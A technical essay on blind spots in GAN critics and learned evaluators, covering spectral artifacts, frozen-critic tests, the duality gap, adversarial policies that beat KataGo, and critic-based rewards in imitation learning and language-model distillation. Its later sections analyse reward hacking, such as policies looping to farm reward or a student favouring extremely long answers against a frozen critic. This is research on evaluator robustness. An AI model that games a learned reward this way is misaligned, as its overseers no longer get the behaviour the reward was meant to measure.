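Even an optimal Wasserstein critic can score a generated example above a real one. Petzka and colleagues demonstrate this with points on a line. In a smaller example, one generated point lies at 0 and two at 10, while two real points lie at 1 and one at 5. The smallest total distance needed to move the generated points onto the real ones is $1+9+5=15$. An optimal critic is a 1-Lipschitz function whose total score on the real points exceeds its total on the generated points by 15. Up to an added constant, its scores must be 0 at position 0, 1 at position 1, −3 at position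 5 and −8 at position 10, so the generated point at 0 scores higher than the real point at 5.

Petzka and colleagues think later updates might correct such errors, and they say the errors don't seem to cause major problems in training. But if the critic's updates stopped at this point, the error would remain.

### Invariances that training adds

Consistency regularization makes a critic insensitive on purpose. It penalizes the critic for giving different scores to two versions of the same image, in the simplest case with the term

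$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[(D(x)-D(A(x)))^2\big]$$

where $A$ is a random alteration such as a small shift. Zhao and colleagues proposed a balanced version, which applies the penalty to both real and generated images and leaves the generator's own training unchanged. They intended it to prevent the alterations from appearing in the generated images.

If the penalty works perfectly, $D(A(x))=D(x)$ for every image, and therefore

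$$\mathbb{E}_z[D(A(G(z)))]=\mathbb{E}_z[D(G(z))]$$

A generator that shifts all its faces at random then gets the same score as one that centres them.

Karras and colleagues observed this effect when they trained on 5,000 photographs of faces using balanced consistency regularization with whole-pixel shifts. The generated faces were jittered, and the average of 10,000 of them was much blurrier than the average real face. With their own method, ADA, the average matched the real one. Rotations of up to 45 degrees also leaked into the generated images. Balanced consistency regularization still improved FID considerably when data were not too scarce, so a good FID doesn't rule out this flaw. Karras and colleagues recommend using it only for alterations that would be acceptable in the generated images, such as mirroring.

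Unlike consistency regularization, ADA does not ask the critic to ignore the alterations, so the critic can learn how often each one should appear. Let $\mathcal T$ be the operation that turns a distribution of images into the distribution of altered images. The alteration does not leak if

$$\mathcal T p_g=\mathcal T p_{\text{data}}\;\Rightarrow\; p_g=p_{\text{data}}$$

This holds whenever $\mathcal T$ is invertible as an operation on distributions, even if individual images cannot be recovered. For example, replacing 90% of images with black ones destroys those images, but the remaining 10% still reveal the original distribution.

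Rotation shows where the condition fails. Suppose the program rotates an upright face with probability $p$, choosing 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees with equal chance:

| Probability $p$ | Upright after augmentation | Each other orientation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62.5% | 12.5% | 50 points |
| 0.8 | 40% | 20% | 20 points |
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 0 |

With probability $p$, each image is rotated by an angle drawn uniformly from 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° before the critic sees it. At $p=1$, a generator that makes upside-down faces has the same augmented distribution as one that makes upright faces. At any lower $p$, the upside-down faces would still appear upside down most often, and the critic can penalize that. Karras and colleagues prove that a random mixture of these rotations is invertible if the discrete Fourier transform of their four probabilities contains no zero. Here the transform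 is $(1,\,1-p,\,1-p,\,1-p)$, so every $p$ below 1 is safe in theory.

Real networks need a larger margin, because they train on finite samples and the difference of $1-p$ becomes hard to detect as $p$ approaches 1. In the experiments, generated images always had the correct orientation when $p$ was below about 0.85. When $p$ was near 1, their orientation was random. In between, the generator sometimes started with a wrong orientation and drifted partway toward the correct one. Karras and colleagues conclude that leaks are unlikely in practice when $p$ is below 0.8.

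A small dataset can push ADA past this limit. With 2,000 faces, ADA raised $p$ until it was augmenting almost every image, and FID began to worsen once $p$ passed about 0.5. Raising $p$ to counter memorization can therefore cause a leak.

### Spectral errors in generated images

Any image is a sum of wave patterns, which the Fourier transform separates by frequency. Low frequencies carry broad shapes and high frequencies carry fine detail. Averaging the strength of the waves at each frequency over all directions gives the reduced spectrum, a curve that shows how much each frequency contributes to the image.

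*Fourier Spectrum Discrepancies in Deep Network Generated Images* (Dzanic, Shah and Witherden, 2019) compared these curves for real and generated images. In real photographs of 1024 × 1024 pixels, the curve fell roughly as the inverse fourth power of frequency from three quarters of the highest frequency, then levelled off near the end. For most generators, it fell more slowly than the inverse first power. StyleGAN2 was closer to real photographs, but its curve also flattened nearer the highest frequencies.

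They fitted two numbers to the end of each curve, its height $b_1$ and its rate of decay $b_2$:

$$c(k)\approx b_1\left(\frac{k}{0.75}\right)^{b_2},\qquad 0.75\le k\le 1$$

A classifier that compared these two numbers with those of its five nearest training examples correctly identified 99.2% of large images as real or generated, using at most 100 training images from each source. Accuracy fell to 94.4% after light JPEG compression and to 83.9% after stronger compression, which removes much of the high-frequency detail. Accuracy was 88.8% on 256 × 256 images.

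Durall, Keuper and Keuper (2020), in *Watch your Up-Convolution*, used the whole reduced spectrum to detect generated images. After training on part of a set of 2,000 images, a standard classifier made no errors on 128 × 128 faces from four GANs, including a Wasserstein GAN with the gradient penalty. It was 85% accurate on single frames from videos with manipulated faces. Detectors can also work without this hand-picked signal. Dzanic and colleagues report that Wang and colleagues trained a deep network on images from one generator and that it recognized images from others reasonably well.

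These detectors prove that the images contain a usable sign of their origin, but they don't prove that the critic's score was insensitive to it. A detector trains on images from a finished generator, while a critic has to keep adjusting to a generator that changes at every step.

In *SSD-GAN*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) changed the strength of high frequencies in different bands of 1,000 real photographs, then scored the photographs with the critic of StyleGAN, the predecessor of StyleGAN2. The average score stayed roughly the same unless they changed a wide range of frequencies. The critic had been trained with the $R_1$ penalty, a stabilizer with a convergence proof, but the penalty had not prevented this insensitivity.

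Chen and colleagues attribute the missed defects to the layers that shrink the image inside the critic. Consider a row of pixels that alternate between 1 and −1, the finest pattern a row can hold. Averaging neighbouring pairs gives 0 everywhere, as for a flat grey row. Keeping every second pixel instead gives 1 everywhere, as for a flat white row. Blurring the image before shrinking it, as StyleGAN's critic does, also removes most of the pattern.

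A critic can preserve the signal if it filters the pixels before shrinking the image. A filter that subtracts each pixel's right-hand neighbour from it turns the alternating row into 2, −2, 2, −2. A ReLU sets the negative values to zero, and averaging pairs then gives 1 everywhere, while a flat row gives 0. Image critics have convolutional layers before they shrink the image, so they can keep fine patterns, although shrinking makes those patterns easier to lose.

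### Whether the generator could have removed the flaw

The competing explanation is that the critic penalizes spectral errors but the generator cannot correct them. Durall and colleagues give good reasons to suspect the generator. It has to enlarge a small grid of numbers into an image, and a common way to double the grid is to insert zeros between the values and then apply a learned filter. For a row $a$ of $N$ values, the transform of the enlarged row is

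$$\hat a^{\text{up}}_k=\sum_{j=0}^{N-1}e^{-2\pi i\,(2j)k/(2N)}\,a_j=\hat a_{k \bmod N},\qquad k=0,\dots,2N-1$$

The enlarged row's spectrum is therefore two copies of the original one. The second copy introduces high frequencies that later filters have to remove. Filling the gaps with averages of the neighbouring values instead leaves too little high-frequency content.

Durall and colleagues reproduced both distortions without a critic, in a network that shrinks photographs and restores them, trained only on pixel errors. Upsampling alone can therefore cause them. A single 3 × 3 filter could not repair the distortions even with an added loss on the spectrum, but three layers of 5 × 5 filters greatly reduced them. GANs trained with that loss and three such layers at the end of the generator also produced nearly correct spectra.

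In *A Closer Look at Fourier Spectrum Discrepancies for CNN-generated Images Detection*, Chandrasegaran, Tran and Cheung (2021) changed only the generator's last enlargement step and kept the critic, loss and training procedure. They ran 39 experiments on faces with three GANs, one of which used the gradient penalty. Every generator that filled the gaps between values with zeros had the spectral error. Of the 24 experiments that filled the gaps from neighbouring values, 22 avoided it, and their images also fooled Dzanic and colleagues' detector. Chandrasegaran and colleagues judged the spectra by eye, but the pattern is consistent.

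Some of the generators that inserted zeros had three layers of 5 × 5 filters after the last enlargement. Durall and colleagues had found that similar layers could remove the error under a loss that measured the spectrum, but these generators, trained only against an ordinary critic, kept it. The results suggest that the generator's design introduced the error and that the critic's score was too weak a training signal to remove it.

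Chen and colleagues found similar evidence in a toy experiment whose real data were a single 16 × 16 checkerboard. A standard GAN failed to reproduce it, but the same generator succeeded when the critic also included a classifier of the image's spectrum, so the generator was capable of producing the pattern.

Schwarz, Liao and Geiger (2021), in *On the Frequency Bias of Generative Models*, tested the generator and the critic separately. They trained generators without a critic to reproduce ten images, using a loss on pixel errors. Generators that upsampled by inserting zeros produced checkerboard patterns, which an extra loss on the logarithm of the spectrum removed. They then trained the pixels of ten images directly against a critic, without a generator, so any remaining error had to come from the critic's signal or the optimization.

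Their test images included synthetic ones with two equally strong groups of frequencies, one low and one high. The critics corrected both groups at about the same pace, so high frequencies are not inherently harder for a critic. The critics had trouble with weak frequencies, whether high or low. In natural photographs the high frequencies are the weak ones, which makes it look as though critics can't detect high frequencies.

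Shrinking the image still made the critic's signal worse. The table gives the peak signal-to-noise ratio of the recovered images, where higher means closer to the target and 10 more means a tenth of the squared error:

| How the critic shrinks the image | Synthetic images | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 16.3 | 25.4 |
| Blurring, then averaging | 23.3 | 24.2 |
| Keeping every second position | 23.3 | 25.5 |
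| No shrinking (a fully connected network) | 26.2 | 28.1 |

Differences other than shrinking between a fully connected critic and a convolutional one could also explain part of the last row's advantage.

StyleGAN2's defects are hard to explain by the generator's last step alone. The generator upsamples by interpolation, which left too little high-frequency content in tests by Schwarz and colleagues, yet StyleGAN2's images have too much. A classifier identified its faces from their spectra 99% of the time.

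### The cost of a more sensitive critic

Schwarz and colleagues tried to correct the flaw by adding a second critic that scores only the reduced spectrum. They measured the result with a spectral classifier, for which 50% accuracy would mean that real and generated images are indistinguishable. For Progressive GAN, an older design, they trained from scratch, and for StyleGAN2 they continued training existing models:

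| Generator and images | Classifier accuracy, without → with second critic | FID, without → with second critic |
|---|---|---|
| Progressive GAN, faces, 64 × 64 | 72% → 62% | 31.0 → 31.0 |
| Progressive GAN, cats, 128 × 128 | 88% → 62% | 106.1 → 114.6 |
| StyleGAN2, cats, 256 × 256 | 92% → 80% | 6.5 → 8.4 |
| StyleGAN2, dogs, 512 × 512 | 92% → 66% | 7.4 → 12.1 |
| StyleGAN2, faces, 1024 × 1024 | 99% → 94% | 2.8 → 3.1 |

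The spectra improved in every row, but FID never did, and for dogs it became much worse. Each accuracy comes from only 200 test images, so small differences mean little. The second critic also has a blind spot, because very different images can share a reduced spectrum.

SSD-GAN uses the spectrum more indirectly. It averages the critic's score with a spectral classifier's score but passes no gradient through the classifier, so the classifier only gives more weight to generated images with poor spectra when the generator trains. Chen and colleagues report that this lowered FID from 25.87 to 15.17 for SNGAN on 128 × 128 bedroom images, and from 4.40 to 4.06 for StyleGAN on faces. But when Schwarz and colleagues tried the method on Progressive GAN, FID rose from 31.0 to 33.7 on faces and from 106.1 to 119.3 on cats. The benefit seems to depend on the GAN and the data.

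Keeping all the detail can be worse than losing some of it. Chen and colleagues also replaced the averaging layers in SNGAN's critic with a wavelet transform, which shrinks the grid but moves the fine detail into extra channels instead of discarding it. FID rose from 25.87 to 148.05 on the bedrooms, but only from 22.61 to 25.95 on 32 × 32 images. Chen and colleagues suspect that the extra detail contains noise as well as useful information, which makes it harder for the critic to learn what the image shows. They add that relying on high frequencies may make a network less robust.

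Slope limits involve a similar trade-off. They keep a faint attack from changing the score much, but they also limit the penalty for an equally faint pattern that the generator leaves in every image. To penalize the pattern more heavily, the critic would need a steeper slope in that direction, which an attacker could also exploit.

Slope limits don't explain the spectral errors above, though. Durall et al. and Chandrasegaran et al. found these errors in GANs with the gradient penalty and in GANs without any slope limit, so removing the stabilizer would not have been enough to make the critic enforce a correct spectrum.

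## Freezing the critic and optimizing against it

During normal training, the critic's updates keep pushing the generator out of any blind spot it enters, so the critic's loss can stay flat for a whole run whether the blind spots are shallow or deep.

Freezing the critic and continuing to optimize against it distinguishes critics that produce the same score curve during joint training. Suppose that each generator update raises the average score of the generated images by 0.1 and each critic update lowers it by 0.1, so the curve is flat. If the critic stops updating, the generator keeps gaining for as long as the score can rise. The total gain might be 1.5 against one critic and 300 against another, even though joint training gives the same flat curve for both.

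### BigGAN's frozen critic

Brock and colleagues took BigGAN runs that had collapsed and went back to copies saved 10,000 or 20,000 iterations before the collapse. They changed one thing and resumed training:

| Change at the saved copy | What happened |
|---|---|
| Freeze the generator | The critic stayed stable and slowly reduced both parts of its loss towards zero |
| Freeze the critic | The generator collapsed at once, and the critic's loss rose above 300, compared with a normal range of 0 to 3 |
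| Lower only the critic's learning rate | Immediate collapse |
| Lower only the generator's learning rate | Later collapse, sometimes by over 100,000 iterations, but image quality stalled or slowly declined |
| Raise either learning rate, or both | Immediate collapse |
| Take more critic steps per generator step | No effect, or a later collapse at the same cost in quality |

A frozen critic's scores for real photographs don't change, so nearly all of the increase in the loss to 300 must have come from generated images, bringing their average score to nearly 300. By comparison, the hinge loss penalizes a real photograph only if it scores below 1.

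Spectral normalization, which BigGAN's critic uses, did not prevent this. With pixel values from −1 to 1, two 128 × 128 colour images can be up to 443 apart in Euclidean distance, so their scores can differ by 300 even if the critic's Lipschitz constant is 1. The constant may be higher because the critic has residual connections.

The learning-rate results also support this. Brock and colleagues suggest that a slowed critic can no longer keep up with the generator, and conclude that training stays stable only if the critic stays close to optimal. But favouring the critic was not enough to prevent collapse.

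These copies came from runs that were about to fail, so the test results may not apply to critics in general. Doubling both learning rates made the saved copies collapse immediately, although BigGAN is not normally unstable when it starts training at those rates. The networks had therefore become more fragile by then, and a critic from a run that never collapses might be harder to optimize against when frozen.

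### The duality gap

A measure from game theory includes a frozen-critic test and applies to any run, collapsing or not. Grnarova, Levy and colleagues (2018), in *A Domain Agnostic Measure for Monitoring and Evaluating GANs*, proposed to track training by the duality gap, which is how much the two networks could gain in total if each optimized against a fixed copy of the other. Let $M(G,D)$ be the original GAN objective, which the critic raises and the generator lowers. Then

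$$\mathrm{DG}(G,D)=\max_{D'}M(G,D')-\min_{G'}M(G',D)$$

The first term measures the generator by holding it fixed and finding the best critic against it. The second term is the frozen-critic test, which holds the critic fixed and finds the generator that does best against it.

To turn the second term into a measure of exploitability, compare it with equilibrium play. When the generator matches the data and the critic outputs ½, the objective is $-2\log2\approx-1.39$. Adding and subtracting this value gives

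$$\mathrm{DG}=\underbrace{\Big[\max_{D'}M(G,D')+2\log 2\Big]}_{\text{generator's shortfall}}+\underbrace{\Big[-2\log 2-\min_{G'}M(G',D)\Big]}_{\text{critic's exploitability}}$$

With networks of unlimited capacity, neither bracket can be negative. The first is twice the Jensen-Shannon divergence between real and generated data. The second can't be negative because a generator that copies the data exactly limits any critic to a value of −1.39 or less, and the best generator does at least as well. The critic's exploitability is infinite for every Dirac-GAN critic with a nonzero slope, and zero for a critic that outputs ½ everywhere.

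Nobody can compute the two extremes exactly for neural networks, so Grnarova and colleagues estimate them in four steps:

1. Split the data into three separate sets, one for training the GAN, one for finding the worst opponents and one for the final measurement.
2. Copy the current critic and train the copy against the fixed generator for a set number of steps, using the second set.
3. Copy the current generator and train the copy against the fixed critic for the same number of steps.
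4. Evaluate both pairings on the third set and subtract.

Starting from copies of the current networks makes the search faster than starting from random weights.

On three toy datasets made of Gaussian clusters, converged runs ended with gaps between 0.03 and 0.14, while unstable runs ended with gaps between 1.22 and 13. A GAN trained on MNIST settled into producing a single digit class, and its gap was flat but well above zero. The run looked stable, but at least one of its networks was far from optimal.

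Grnarova and colleagues also compared four GANs on CIFAR-10, using 150 search steps. They report the gap and its first term, from which subtraction gives the critic's exploitability. They define the objective with a factor of ½, but their values fit the version without it, so the table uses −1.39 as the equilibrium value:

| GAN | FID | Duality gap | Generator's shortfall | Critic's exploitability |
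|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stabilizer on the critic | 28.65 | 2.36 | 0.32 | 2.04 |
| Spectral normalization | 22.25 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Spectral normalization and gradient penalty | 23.46 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Wasserstein loss and gradient penalty | 72.23 | 4.53 | 1.19 | 3.34 |

Most of the unstabilized GAN's gap comes from its critic. Spectral normalization cut the critic's exploitability by more than 90%, which is the best evidence here that a stabilizer can also make a frozen critic harder to exploit. The Wasserstein critic's figure is hard to interpret because the comparison used an objective that requires scores that work as probabilities, and the critic wasn't trained to produce them.

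The critic's term in the duality gap can also get worse while the images improve. For the unstabilized GAN, FID had a correlation of only 0.32 with the gap but 0.88 with its first term, which depends on the generator alone. Grnarova and colleagues suspect that the generator was improving as the critic deteriorated. With spectral normalization, FID's correlation with the gap was 0.93.

### Why a weak search understates exploitability

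The true minimum in the critic's term is at least as low as anything a search finds. If 150 steps lower the objective from −1.39 to −1.52, the critic's exploitability is at least 0.13, apart from sampling error, and a longer search may find more. Grnarova and colleagues measured the gap of five GANs, trained on eight Gaussian clusters, after searches of different lengths:

| Clusters the GAN covered | Gap after 500 steps | Gap after 2,000 steps |
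|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.014 | 0.06 |
| 8 | 0.009 | 0.02 |
| 8 | 0.008 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 10.02 | 12.3 |
| 1 | 10.84 | 13.7 |

The gap grew in four of the five cases, and in the first it more than quadrupled. The ranking of the GANs stayed the same, so Grnarova and colleagues conclude that a short search does no harm as long as every model gets the same number of steps. That is reasonable for choosing between models, but someone who wants to keep a critic frozen still needs to know how much an opponent could gain. In a one-dimensional problem where they could find the worst generator with a fine grid search, the short search came fairly close to the true gap, but image generators have far more ways to fool a critic.

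Where the search starts also matters. Sidheekh, Aimen and colleagues (2020) point out in *On Duality Gap as a Measure for Monitoring GAN Training* that gradient descent cannot leave a point where the gradient is zero. GAN training often stops at such points without reaching an equilibrium. If the search starts at one, the copied networks never move, and the estimated gap is zero even though one of the networks could improve.

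Suppose, for example, that the generator's loss against a frozen critic is $a^2-b^2$, where $a$ and $b$ are its two parameters. At $a=b=0$ both slopes are zero, so gradient descent that starts there never moves and finds nothing to exploit. If it starts at $b=0.01$ with a learning rate of 0.1, each step multiplies $b$ by 1.2. After 26 steps $b$ is above 1, and the loss continues to fall without limit.

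Sidheekh and colleagues therefore add a little random noise to the copied weights before the search. They argue, from earlier theory on saddle points, that a search started from perturbed weights will almost always escape such points. At a real equilibrium the noise should make little difference, and on toy data the estimates with and without noise both settled near zero when training converged. Because the noise is small, the search stays close to the current generator and can still miss a blind spot that only a very different generator would reach.

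Even an exact duality gap measures only the critic's payoff. Grnarova and colleagues describe a critic at equilibrium that outputs ½ on all eight clusters of a toy dataset and 0 elsewhere. A new generator trained against this frozen critic collapsed to a single cluster. Its samples still scored about ½, so the gap was 0.002. The critic is almost unexploitable by this measure, but its score does not penalize a generator for missing seven of the eight clusters. A frozen-critic test on images therefore needs to check variety as well as the quality of single images.

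### Judging with a fresh critic

A newly initialized critic provides an independent check on the generator. One freezes the finished generator, trains the new critic to separate its images from real photographs that the GAN never trained on, and tests the critic on a third set of photographs. If these sets overlapped, the new critic could do well by memorizing, as BigGAN's critics did.

Comparing its result with the old critic's result on the same test images gives

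$$M(G,D_{\text{fresh}})-M(G,D_{\text{old}})$$

Suppose the old critic reaches −1.35, close to the −1.39 of a critic that can't tell the images apart, and the fresh one reaches −1.10. The old critic then failed to use differences between real and generated images that could have raised its value by at least 0.25. This check covers only the images the generator makes now, so it complements the frozen-critic test, which looks for images that a different generator could make.

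The first term of the duality gap, which Grnarova and colleagues call the minimax loss, is close to this procedure. By default, computing it means continuing to train the old critic instead of starting a new one, so it can inherit the old critic's insensitivities. But it needs only a batch of samples, so it also works for generators that never trained against a critic.

Grnarova and colleagues tested the minimax loss on CIFAR-10 images with known faults, training a separate critic for 1,000 steps. In some tests, the set standing in for generated images contained real photographs from only two, four or eight of the ten classes. In others, it contained classes missing from the real set, or only a few distinct images per class. The minimax loss and FID responded to all three faults, but the Inception Score did not detect the extra classes or the repeated images. The minimax loss also got worse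 as noise, blur or swirls distorted the photographs more.

A fresh critic can still share the old one's blind spots if the two have the same architecture, for example if both lose fine detail when they shrink the image. Being new doesn't protect it either. It has trained against a single generator, so freezing it and optimizing against it would repeat the original experiment.

### Frozen opponents in Go

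The rules of a board game determine who wins, so we can see whether an opponent has exploited a frozen player without a separate measure of quality. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned by self-play, always facing a version of itself, so the two sides improved together, much as a generator and critic do. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the program then searches ahead. The number of visits measures how much it searches before each move.

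In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) froze KataGo and trained an adversary to beat it. The adversary could query KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights or gradients. It started from random weights and trained only on its own moves, first against early, weak versions of KataGo and then against later versions that used more search. When planning ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies.

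The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search by tricking it into passing too early. Training the adversary took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule against early passing, and the same adversary lost all 1,000 games.

A second adversary, trained against the repaired KataGo with about 14% of KataGo's training computation, lured it into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. The adversary won all 1,048 games against the repaired KataGo when it played without search, and 95.7% of 1,052 games when it used 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Against the original KataGo at 10 million visits, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. For most of a lost game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, often until one move before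 the capture.

Human amateurs beat this adversary, so it hadn't become a better Go player than KataGo. It had found a set of positions that KataGo's network misjudged. Years of self-play hadn't exposed the error because KataGo's only opponent was a copy of itself, which misjudged the same positions.

KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of self-play games from ring positions. The old adversary then won almost no games, but after further training it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested this defence and two others by training new adversaries against each defended program. *Beyond the Board*, an account of the same work on the research institute FAR.AI's website, gives one more win rate at a higher search setting.

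| Defence | Adversary | Win rate | KataGo's visits per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in self-play, December 2023 | uses a new trick in which KataGo gives away two stones | 91% | 512 |
| Ring positions in self-play, December 2023 | ring attack | 65% | 4,096 |
| same | same | 27% | 65,536 |
| Ring positions in self-play, May 2024 | larger ring attack | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | the last adversary of the nine rounds | 42% | 65,536 |
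| Nine rounds of attack and defence | ring attack trained separately | 81% | 512 |
| same | same | 4% | 4,096 |
| Vision transformer in place of a convolutional network | ring attack | 78% | 65,536 |

In the nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues alternately trained an adversary against a frozen KataGo and KataGo against the frozen adversary, which resembles GAN training with very long turns. The defense only partly succeeded. The separately trained adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits with less than 5% of the defended program's computation, but it stopped improving at 4,096 visits. Attacks now required more computation, especially against a program that searches deeply.

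Tseng and colleagues trained a vision transformer, rather than a convolutional network, from scratch by self-play. The ring attack still worked, so the convolutional design is an unlikely cause. They consider self-play a likely one. A fresh critic with a new architecture may therefore keep the old weakness if it is trained in the same way.

The more recent *When Actions Disappear* (2026) tests a different attack on self-play agents in small games, mostly simplified poker. Its adversary removes some of the agent's legal actions. In one family of poker games, choosing which actions to remove did 2.2 times as much damage as removing them at random when the game had 50 states, and 4.8 times as much when it had 5,531. The agents did not recover with further training. This adversary changes the rules instead of playing within them, so the result is less informative about frozen critics than the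 Go experiments are.

KataGo is a player, not a critic, and self-play differs from GAN training in many details. But the Go experiments show that a system can improve steadily through joint training until it is far better than any human, and still lose to a weak opponent that trains against a frozen copy of it.

### Forgetting earlier fakes

A critic can also lose its ability to recognize old fakes, because the only fakes in each update are the generator's current ones. *Generative Adversarial Network Training is a Continual Learning Problem* (2018) treats each version of the generator as a new task for the critic. Neural networks trained on a sequence of tasks tend to forget the earlier ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Once the critic has forgotten old fakes, the generator can go back to producing them, and training can cycle.

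Thanh-Tung and Tran (2018), in *Catastrophic forgetting and mode collapse in GANs*, find that the critic forgets even though the real data never change. How much it forgets depends on how much successive versions of the generator differ. They also report that when a GAN reaches a good equilibrium, the critic's score has a wide local maximum at each real training image. A generator whose samples lie near such a maximum would tend to stay there even if the critic stopped updating. They show that forgetting keeps these maxima from forming, so it may also make a frozen critic easier to exploit.

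Most of the evidence links forgetting to unstable training. *Self-Supervised GAN to Counter Forgetting* (2018) shows substantial forgetting in a toy setting, even between similar tasks. *Self-Supervised GANs via Auxiliary Rotation Loss* (2018) measures how much information about image classes the critic's features contain in a GAN trained without class labels. This information increases early in training and later declines, and the decline accompanies instability. Adding a self-supervised task for the critic, which needs no human labels, prevented the decline. None of these results shows forgetting in a run that stayed stable throughout.

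The Dirac-GAN shows that forgetting is possible in such a run. With a gradient penalty of strength $\gamma=1$, the generator moves towards the data without oscillating. Suppose it starts at $\theta=1$ and the critic starts with slope $\psi=0$. In the linear approximation,

$$\theta(t)=e^{-t/2}\Big(1+\frac t2\Big),\qquad \psi(t)=\frac t2\,e^{-t/2}$$

The critic's score for the generator's first output, the point 1, differs from its score for the real data by exactly $\psi$. This difference rises to 0.37 at $t=2$ and then shrinks to about 0.0005 at $t=20$. By then the critic hardly distinguishes the two, although nothing in the run oscillated. A critic for images might keep more of what it learned, since it has many more parameters than this one.

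A direct test on a smooth image training run would save the generator at intervals and use the final critic to score samples from every saved version. Grnarova and colleagues tried a similar version of the duality gap, which picks the worst opponents from saved copies of the two networks instead of training new ones. Including copies from later in training worked better than using past ones alone. Sidheekh and colleagues object that the worst possible opponent may never have appeared during training, so this shortcut can find forgotten fakes but will miss weaknesses that no saved generator exploited.

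Tseng and colleagues ran such a test across the nine rounds of Go training by playing every version of KataGo against every adversary. With at least 16 visits per move, each version usually beat all the earlier adversaries as well as the one it had just trained against. They attribute this to KataGo's training data, which still contained games from all the earlier rounds. Keeping old fakes in a critic's training data might prevent forgetting in the same way. But that would not be enough to make the critic safe to freeze, since the KataGo version that beat the first eight adversaries still lost 42% of its games against the ninth.

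## Critics as rewards for control policies and language models

In reinforcement learning, a policy becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned a high numerical reward. A critic's score can serve as the reward, which is useful when nobody can write down a formula for good driving or a good answer. Unlike an image generator, the policy doesn't need the critic's gradient. If it occasionally finds an exploit by chance, training will make that exploit more common. When the reward rises without any improvement in what it was meant to measure, the policy is reward hacking.

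### Imitating an expert

Generative adversarial imitation learning, which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, trains a policy from recordings of an expert. The critic learns to tell the expert's behaviour from the policy's. Its output $D(s,a)$ estimates the probability that an action $a$ in a situation $s$ came from the expert, and the policy's reward for that step is

$$r(s,a)=-\log\big(1-D(s,a)\big)$$

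Both networks keep training, as in a GAN.

This reward is never negative, so the policy earns something for every extra step, even a step that the critic is fairly sure the expert wouldn't take. Suppose that future rewards count as much as present ones and that the policy earns nothing after an episode ends. A policy that goes round in a loop for 1,000 steps at $D=0.1$ earns three times as much as one that completes the task in 50 steps at $D=0.5$:

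$$1000\times(-\log 0.9)\approx 105,\qquad 50\times(-\log 0.5)\approx 35$$

Other formulas turn the same critic's output into a reward, and each favours a different behaviour:

| Reward per step | Loop for 1,000 steps at $D=0.1$ | Finish in 50 steps at $D=0.5$ | Give up after one step at $D=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-\log(1-D)$ | **105.4** | 34.7 | 0.1 |
| $\log D$ | −2,302.6 | −34.7 | **−2.3** |
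| $\log D-\log(1-D)$ | −2,197.2 | **0** | −2.2 |

The second reward is never positive, so the policy does best by ending the episode at once. With the third, finishing the task is better in this example, but if the critic gave the policy 0.4 at each of the 50 steps, finishing would earn −20 and ending at once would be better.

A smoother critic doesn't help, because none of these totals depends on the critic's slope. The convergence proofs describe a critic that outputs ½ everywhere, so its slope is zero. With that critic and the first reward, the policy receives a total reward of 693 for 1,000 steps and 35 for 50, whatever it does.

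Discounting, which multiplies each later reward by a further factor $\gamma$, can remove the incentive to loop. At $\gamma=0.99$, looping returns 10.5 and finishing the task returns 27.4, but at $\gamma=0.999$ looping returns more, 66.6 against 33.8. The critic's continuing updates can also help, but without discounting they have to push $D$ below 0.034 at every step of the loop before looping returns less than finishing. Giving all episodes the same length removes the problem.

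### What a perfect critic of text would reward

Text systems usually score an answer once, or average the score over its words, so a longer answer doesn't automatically get more reward. Even a critic that makes no mistakes causes a different problem if it stops updating.

Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, trained small language models to imitate GPT-5-Chat. This is distillation, in which a student model learns from a larger teacher. Outsiders can read the teacher's answers but not the probabilities behind them, so Chi and colleagues trained a critic to tell the teacher's answers from the student's and used its score as the student's reward. For a teacher answer $y_T$ and a student answer $y_S$ to the same prompt, the critic's loss is

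$$-\log\sigma\big(D(y_T)-D(y_S)\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, give the best possible critic for this loss. Let $\tau(y)$ and $q(y)$ be the probabilities that the teacher and the student give answer $y$ to a fixed prompt. The critic meets answers $y$ and $y'$ with $y$ as the teacher's in proportion to $\tau(y)q(y')$, and the other way round in proportion to $\tau(y')q(y)$. The loss is lowest when $\sigma(D(y)-D(y'))$ equals the first share of the total, which gives

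$$D(y)-D(y')=\log\frac{\tau(y)}{q(y)}-\log\frac{\tau(y')}{q(y')}$$

Up to a constant for each prompt, the best score is therefore $\log(\tau(y)/q(y))$. It is high for answers that the teacher gives more often than the student does, however rare they are. Suppose there are only three possible answers:

| Answer | Teacher | Student | Best critic's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90% | 50% | 0.59 |
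| Wrong | 9% | 49.99% | −1.71 |
| Correct but extremely long | 1% | 0.01% | 4.61 |

If the critic stops updating at this point, a student that maximizes the critic's score will write only the extremely long answer, which the teacher gives one time in a hundred. If the critic keeps updating, the long answer's score falls as the student uses it more, reaching 0 when the student uses it as often as the teacher does.

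Most of these systems also penalize the policy for drifting away from a reference model. The penalty is a coefficient $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. If the reference is the student that the frozen critic trained on, the best policy is

$$\pi(y)\;\propto\; q(y)\left(\frac{\tau(y)}{q(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

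At $\beta=1$ this is exactly the teacher's distribution, so a frozen critic would be safe. At $\beta=0.5$ the student gives the long answer 38% of the time. The systems below use coefficients between 0.001 and 0.02. They also rescale their rewards, so the numbers don't carry over directly, but a weak penalty allows a lot of exploitation.

### Four systems that keep the critic training

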